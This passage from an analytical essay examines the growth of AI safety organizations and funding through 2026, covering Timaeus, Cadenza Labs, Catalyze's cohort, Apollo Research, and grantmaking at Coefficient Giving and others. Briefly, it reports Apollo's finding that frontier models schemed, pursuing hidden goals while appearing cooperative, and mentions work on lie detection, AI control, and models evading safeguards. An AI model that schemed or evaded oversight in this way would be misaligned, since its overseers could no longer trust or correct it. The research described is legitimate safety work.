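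Kidd's answer works well if dilution only means a lower average. But somebody has to enforce the high standards, and reviewers already have too many applications to judge carefully. More groups also mean more research for senior people to read and more weak results to correct. Even the people calling for more generalists in 2026, who want the field to grow, thought that additional researchers were bringing smaller returns, especially outside the top 10% of research talent.

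### Timaeus and Cadenza Labs

Evidence about new groups is biased toward success, because survivors publish results and job notices, while groups that close often just stop posting. Two cases partly avoid this bias because Hobbhahn singled them out in his 2023 post, before anyone knew how they would turn out. He wrote that he would have funded these two lines of work, both by fairly junior researchers, with at least $500,000 for a year if he had had the money.

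One was Jesse Hoogland's work on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that relates the geometry of a model's possible parameter settings to how the model learns. A month later, *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced an organization to pursue it. Its founders didn't yet know whether the theory was useful for deep learning. In its first progress report, Timaeus said it was unclear whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at sufficient scale, or whether its predictions held for realistic language models.

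By the end of 2024, Timaeus had published a series of papers confirming key predictions and had applied its techniques to models with billions of parameters. In January 2026 it had hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London, according to the job notice *Research Scientist and Research Engineer Roles*. In April it was recruiting three more scientists and an engineer. These are the organization's own accounts, and they show that the approach is workable, but not that it makes AI safer. Still, Timaeus had an unusual idea and spent its first year finding out whether it worked, as the critic of replication had wanted.

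The other line of work was Kaarel's research on finding out what a model internally represents as true, regardless of its output. Kaarel was research lead of Cadenza Labs, a group that had formed during MATS and was looking for funding when Hobbhahn's post appeared. The group later turned to lie detection. Two of its members presented Liars' Bench, a benchmark for deception detectors, at a workshop described in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*. In summer 2026, it led a public competition with Northeastern University and the research computing project NDIF, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), in which teams had to detect when language models were lying. EleutherAI, a research group that competed, tried hundreds of detectors on more than 30 datasets, according to its *Aletheia Retrospective*.

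Both groups that Hobbhahn picked were still producing research in 2026. That is a good forecasting record, but it covers only two groups. He also chose them because they looked exceptional, so an ordinary new group would presumably do worse.

### Catalyze's eleven

An incubator's cohort is closer to an ordinary sample of new organizations, although the incubator also selects its participants. Catalyze's pilot ran in London in the winter of 2024/25 and produced eleven organizations.

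| Organization | Project | Legal form at the time | Money sought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiser Human | Testing whether AI can evade safeguards | Probably nonprofit | $400,000 |
| Unnamed startup (Thibodeau) | Automating safety research | For-profit | $400,000 |
| TamperSec | Detecting tampering with AI hardware | For-profit | Up to $2 million |
| Netholabs | Brain recordings for whole brain emulation | For-profit | Not stated |
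| More Light | Protecting insiders at AI labs who speak up | Nonprofit | About $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | Automating safety research | Probably nonprofit | $100,000 |
| Luthien | AI control tools for practical use | Nonprofit | $500,000 |
| Live Theory | Research methods that adapt to context | Nonprofit | $100,000–500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Testing agents that run for days or weeks | Probably nonprofit | $50,000–200,000 |
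| Aintelope | Biologically inspired alignment | Nonprofit | About $475,000 |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for staff at AI labs | Nonprofit | $264,000–532,000 |

The ten groups that named a sum wanted up to about $5.8 million in total, or $580,000 each, a little over half the cost per group in the example. The list is also some evidence against the prediction that new organizations crowd into popular areas. Two groups worked on AI control and two on automating research, but others worked on hardware tampering, whistleblower protection and mouse brains, which were not popular areas, whether or not they were good choices.

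Catalyze Impact reported to its funders that participants estimated the program had sped up their founding by about 11 months on average. At the end, 85% rated their time in the in-person phase as at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. These are participants' own guesses about what would have happened without the program, made before anyone could see results. In the same report, Catalyze Impact highlighted three "promising" organizations, which tells us little about the other eight.

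Some have continued. Luthien, for example, has been preparing to turn from a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. But there seems to be no public follow-up showing which of the eleven have closed, so we can't yet replace the example's six in ten with a failure rate from this cohort. Catalyze could provide much of the missing information by publishing a one-line update on each organization every year.

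### Apollo Research

Apollo Research is the most successful case here and the least representative, since we are discussing Hobbhahn's argument partly because his organization did well. But it was a new group with a first-time founder, and it became useful quickly. Within its first year, it had a contract to develop deception tests for the UK government's AI safety institute and had tested an OpenAI product before release.

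Apollo's best-known result came in December 2024, when it tested six frontier models for scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. Several proved capable of it when the researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*). The following year, Apollo and OpenAI found behavior consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several frontier models and tried out an early method for reducing it (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025).

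In 2026 Apollo Research had about 35 people in London and three in a new San Francisco office, and it planned another office in Washington, according to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, because it doubted that a nonprofit could meet the growing demand for its work. It raised money from investors and now sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents and blocks unwanted actions. Two seats on its planned board are for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. A safety group could well drift from its purpose once it has investors and a product to sell, and it is too early to know how well these seats protect against that.

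In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organizations assess its models from inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months there, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo will publish two reports. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable.

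Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Apollo, which didn't exist in early 2023, had become one of the few groups OpenAI would give access to, but OpenAI still controlled how much Apollo could see.

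## Funders, grantmakers and founders

Hobbhahn was least sure of the fourth premise, that funders have money for new organizations. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* he supported it mainly with past spending. Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, which gives away the investor Jaan Tallinn's money) and a few others had been spending high double-digit millions of dollars a year on AI safety, and the total was probably rising. He guessed that they would also fund reasonable new groups.

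People looking for money told Hobbhahn it was scarce, while the larger funders told him that AI safety was their biggest priority and that they wanted to spend a lot on it. He suspected that funders were waiting for good proposals while potential founders, who had seen funding shrink, hesitated to make any.

### The starter package

To end the stand-off, Hobbhahn wanted funders to announce a standard offer, which he called a "starter package". He describes it twice, with different numbers. In the first version, up to five people would each get $100,000 to $300,000 to do research for about a year, and the money would have to cover salaries, computing power, food and an office. In the second, five people would share $250,000 to $500,000 for six months, or $100,000 to $200,000 per person per year.

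Hobbhahn would have given this money to fairly junior people with "a somewhat reasonable plan". He suggested that funders who were nervous about creating an organization could pay for a temporary working group first. He also told founders to look beyond the usual donors, to venture capital and to the government grants he expected soon. The government money did arrive. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since worked with partners to assemble a £27 million fund for alignment research, and chose 60 grantees from more than 800 applications in the first round.

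### What funders said in 2023

Hobbhahn counted 5 to 10 funders within effective altruism, the charitable movement that supplied much of the field's money. Kwa replied that only two of them, Open Philanthropy and SFF, could fund anything on a large scale, and that Open Philanthropy was spending less than before FTX collapsed. Kwa later added a note to the comment saying that the impact of the cash-strapped nonprofits was too uncertain to conclude that funding was the bottleneck. That largely concedes Agarwalla's objection in the same thread.

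Cotra's reply, five days after the post, was more informative because she would have handled the applications. She wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety and might fund some new organizations, but that people who founded one after reading Hobbhahn's post might not find it easy to get money. She had started making grants in November 2022, spent the first few months on applicants who had lost FTX funding, and had been busy with renewals and referrals since then. She chose not to open a general call for proposals because she couldn't have kept up with the replies.

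She also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than to do a PhD. Open Philanthropy's senior staff had not had time to work out a policy on new organizations, so she had to think through each proposal from scratch and was more hesitant to take one on. A shortage of grantmakers therefore hurt new organizations more than other applicants. Another commenter was surprised that a funder that had made more than $300 million in AI grants had so few grantmakers.

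Linch, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), said the fund was short of money and strategic direction. Even if it doubled its fundraising, it would probably support independent researchers and existing grantees before most new organizations. Linch guessed that Open Philanthropy lacked grantmakers or a strategy, but wasn't sure it was trying very hard to hire, and thought it might be saving money for later. Linch also said that SFF had trouble hiring good grantmakers, and that other funders in the movement either couldn't judge technical work or didn't dare to fund projects that Open Philanthropy had passed over.

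In 2023 a large funder had money, but a new group had little chance of getting a quick funding decision, so Hobbhahn's "maybe" was about right.

Open Philanthropy began to fix this almost at once. In October 2023, *New roles on my team* advertised several jobs in Open Philanthropy's technical safety group, as part of a drive to fill more than 20 positions. In early 2025 it felt able to invite proposals from anyone, and its *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million, some of which new research organizations could apply for.

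### From $168 million to $1 billion

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and in September it expected to pass $1 billion for the year.

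Other funders have grown too. The table uses estimates from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which counts AI safety work a little differently.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | AI safety staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 2 |
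| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | 2 |

These numbers are rough. The Longview forecast, for example, doubles what Longview moved in the first half of the year, and some money may appear in two rows. Taken at face value, the total more than triples, from $535 million to about $1.8 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share falls from three quarters to a little over half. Few people would now say the field is short of money overall, although individual groups can still be short of it.

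### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who has long led AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving and posts as lukeprog, argued that the field was now limited by a shortage of grantmakers. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people could find and evaluate projects for them. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If the organization hired one fewer grantmaker, he argued, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

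Part of the reason is that grantmakers' work has changed. They can assess incoming proposals, renew and enlarge past grants, or do what funders call active grantmaking, where they decide that a project should exist, recruit a founder and help set it up. Coefficient Giving had moved toward active grantmaking because nobody was sending it good proposals for many of the gaps it saw, such as the lack of a credible scorecard of AI companies. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar. Muehlhauser agreed that founders were also scarce, but thought grantmakers could find more by spending longer looking.

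Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes evaluates grants for SFF, was not convinced. He could name five organizations, including Apollo and METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. SFF hires people like him for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars using common sense. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this works, and why SFF shouldn't stop if it does harm.

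Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but gave several reasons why a good one might still have a funding gap. It might want money from other donors to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving. Its extra spending might be useful but fall below the funder's bar. Or it might be waiting for staff to review its new plans. Another commenter said Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five. Muehlhauser added that the new hires on his team would probably spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, whereas SFF, as far as he knew, almost always responds to applications. This is a reasonable answer about SFF, but it narrows the original claim, since much of the money is unspent for lack of projects rather than for lack of staff to read applications.

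Alexander also complained that organizations announce they desperately need people, then reject thousands of smart people who put a lot of effort into applying. He had stopped urging friends to apply. Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient Giving had hired several generalists straight out of university who quickly did well. A later commenter noted that the four he named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser also said that hiring rounds often ended with too few people above the bar, which Coefficient Giving kept high partly because managers' time was scarce.

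The round he was advertising had extended its deadline for lack of applications. In June an unsuccessful applicant posted the rejection email, in which Coefficient Giving said it had received over 1,500. Both accounts can be true if few of the 1,500 were suitable. But that puts the funder in a situation very close to the one Hobbhahn complained about in 2023, with many applicants, a high bar, and too few experienced people to train those just below it.

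Marcus Abramovitch tried to check the claim with arithmetic. JulianHazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, had estimated that there were 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. Abramovitch assumed 50 grantmakers and roughly 1,400 people in the field, or 28 people per grantmaker. At about ten people per organization, each grantmaker would cover fewer than three organizations. Many of the 1,400 also work for companies or governments and need no grants.

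A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the relevant number is how many people could be working on AI safety if someone funded them, not the ratio, and that much of grantmakers' work is bringing such people in. This reply has some merit. At $200,000 per person, the $30 million that Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to move would pay 150 people for a year, over five times Abramovitch's 28. If funders want to spend at that rate on salaries, most of the people they pay will have to come from outside today's field.

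Abramovitch answered that a surplus of money doesn't show a need for more grantmakers, since it could equally mean that talented grantmakers should run projects themselves. Aaron Scher, another commenter, made the same point more carefully. Scher thought that funders in 2026 had plenty of money and few strong applicants, and that in this situation hiring more grantmakers helps only if active grantmaking works. Scher expected active grantmaking to be very hard and had seen no evidence to justify confidence in it.

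This is the best objection in the thread, and Coefficient Giving could do more to answer it. Muehlhauser reports "strong success" but gives no figures. Coefficient Giving's answer would be much more persuasive if it listed the organizations its staff have started this way, what each has produced, and which have closed.

### Vetting grants less

Buhl, who had done some incubator work, asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate grants less thoroughly. Buhl guessed that it was because active grants were better, but had doubts about those too. It is hard to pass on a vision, and the people able to carry it out usually have something equally good to do already, so founding one project yourself is often better than persuading others to found two.

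Hazell, who is also a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, replied in June that funders already seemed to be investigating less rigorously than a year before. By September Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. He is setting up an institute to get top mathematicians working on AI safety. Buhl's suggestion was a good one, but Coefficient Giving still named staff time as its main constraint.

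Lighter vetting has its own risks. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave many outsiders budgets to make grants from, a practice called regranting. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, suspects the field may be in another freewheeling period and asks which grants did the most harm in the last one.

Others are trying to share the work of evaluation. Lightcone Commons, a new platform from the team that runs LessWrong, lets donors rely on outside evaluators with good track records and split the cost of a project. It uses the same process as SFF and has decided its first round of grants. If it does well, it would support Alexander's view that people can evaluate projects part-time, at least when the projects already have a founder.

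### Why the field has few founders

In November 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS offered several reasons why few people in AI safety start organizations. The people most worried about AI catastrophe tend to be skeptical, cautious and fond of theory, and such people rarely enjoy raising money and launching companies. The field also rewards research more than founding. Researchers often get higher status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers, and many of the best-known founders, Hobbhahn among them, are known mainly as researchers. Kidd traced this emphasis on research to the academics who started the movements AI safety grew out of. He also blamed grantmakers, who had sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organizations.

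Kidd acknowledged that he has a conflict of interest as an AI safety founder and that his post contained many "hot takes" with less evidence than he would have liked. His claim about grantmakers fits what Cotra wrote in 2023. His claim about temperament is harder to check and may confuse cause and effect. If funders made founding slow and risky for years, prudent people would have avoided it whatever their temperament.

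Hobbhahn proposed, among other things, that funders issue a call specifically for new organizations, with examples of what they wanted people to found. Coefficient Giving issued such a call ten months later.

### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind* in September 2026 to invite people to found AI safety initiatives. It lists ideas, but applicants can also propose their own. *About Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress" and promises a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. The funder is also sending out talent scouts and is especially interested in staff at frontier AI companies.

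The table compares Hobbhahn's package for five people with the funding tiers in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Tailwind, the lowest annual rate is the smallest grant spread over the longest period, and the highest is the largest grant spread over the shortest.

| Offer | Amount | Period | Rate per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starter package, first version | $500,000–1.5 million | About 12 months | $500,000–1.5 million |
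| Starter package, second version | $250,000–500,000 | 6 months | $500,000–1 million |
| Tailwind pre-seed | $200,000–2 million | 9–18 months | $130,000–2.7 million |
| Tailwind seed | $2–20 million | 18–36 months | $670,000–13 million |
| Tailwind scale | $20–200 million or more | Not fixed | – |

Both versions of the starter package fit inside the pre-seed tier. Applicants don't need a legal entity or a finished idea, since the money can pay for developing the idea, and they can ask for a seed grant after three months if things go well. The founder's pay should be competitive. The terms are what Hobbhahn wanted three years earlier, though somewhat more generous.

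But Hobbhahn and Coefficient Giving have different founders in mind. Hobbhahn meant junior researchers, who he thought could start by replicating other people's work. Coefficient Giving wants "exceptional people" who can explain how their project would reduce the risk of catastrophe, especially those who have already built complex systems, run companies or done deep research. A junior team could still apply, but it would compete with these more experienced applicants.

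The advice on when not to found an organization also partly addresses West's 2023 objection. Under this advice, people who can't commit considerable time over several years should consider joining a team instead. Others should first talk to people already working on the problem, because an existing organization may have the expertise, reputation or scarce resources the project needs. Coefficient Giving will consider funding a new team inside such an organization, so the choice between founding and joining is less stark than it was in Hobbhahn's exchange with West.

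Smaller projects have another option in EA Funds, which is closing LTFF and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that will typically give less than $150,000. LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. It also prefers open applications to active grantmaking for finding such projects, because a funder that works from its own list of gaps will miss the ones nobody thought to ask for. That is a real weakness of active grantmaking, but the new fund has only about $1 million so far.

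By early December 2026, Coefficient Giving did not seem to have announced any grants from Tailwind. It had said at the start that it didn't know how much interest to expect. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) gives a hint of that interest from a much smaller experiment, a two-week program in San Francisco for people who want to found safety organizations. The organizers advertised everywhere they could think of for two days and got five sign-ups, three of them spam. After a few more days of searching hard, they filled 30 places and turned good people away. This supports Muehlhauser's view that time spent looking produces founders, although signing up for two weeks is a much smaller commitment than starting an organization.

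### The $160 million bet on Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a new organization quite unlike those Hobbhahn described. Resolution works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments, using AI systems for some of the research. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was previously chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026), it gets $108 million for certain and another $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing power. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation.

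The same $160 million would have paid for 160 five-person groups for a year, at $1 million each. Choosing them would have taken one person about 30 years, at two weeks per application and one acceptance in five. So the shortage of grantmakers affects who gets funded as well as how much funding is given. A funder with lots of money and few staff has a strong reason to prefer large grants to well-known people, even if it thinks just as highly of small junior teams.

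Existing groups have benefited from the same incentive. Coefficient Giving made most of its grants above $20 million for AI and other catastrophic risks in 2026. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. In 2023, Hobbhahn feared that Redwood's contraction might have made funders too conservative.

The bet on Resolution could still be right. Senior researchers can provide the agenda and mentorship that junior groups lack. But Resolution will be recruiting from the same small pool of experienced researchers as everyone else, and paying salaries well above those of most nonprofits.

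### Money from the Anthropic listing

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). One percent of that would exceed Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety commitments for 2026. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund.

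The listing has had little visible effect on AI safety donations. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The co-founders' pledge has no public timetable or breakdown by cause, and charities for global health and animal welfare are preparing for the money too. According to Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political donations for its fund but has said little else about what it will support. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, forecasts that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this depends on OpenAI going public as well.

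Funders are already acting on the forecast. Coefficient Giving cites the expected increase in funding as one reason to spend faster now, since organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use more money well. If the money doesn't come, some of the groups that expanded will struggle financially.

Donors could also lose the money they have. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose around 80% of their value within two years. Claude gave one person Chen consulted an estimate of 10%, though that person would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, both have much of their wealth invested in AI. In such a crash, the old and new donors would have less to give at the same time, much as FTX's collapse hit many grantees at once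 in 2022. AI might also progress more slowly, which would make the money less urgent, but the new organizations would still need to pay their staff.
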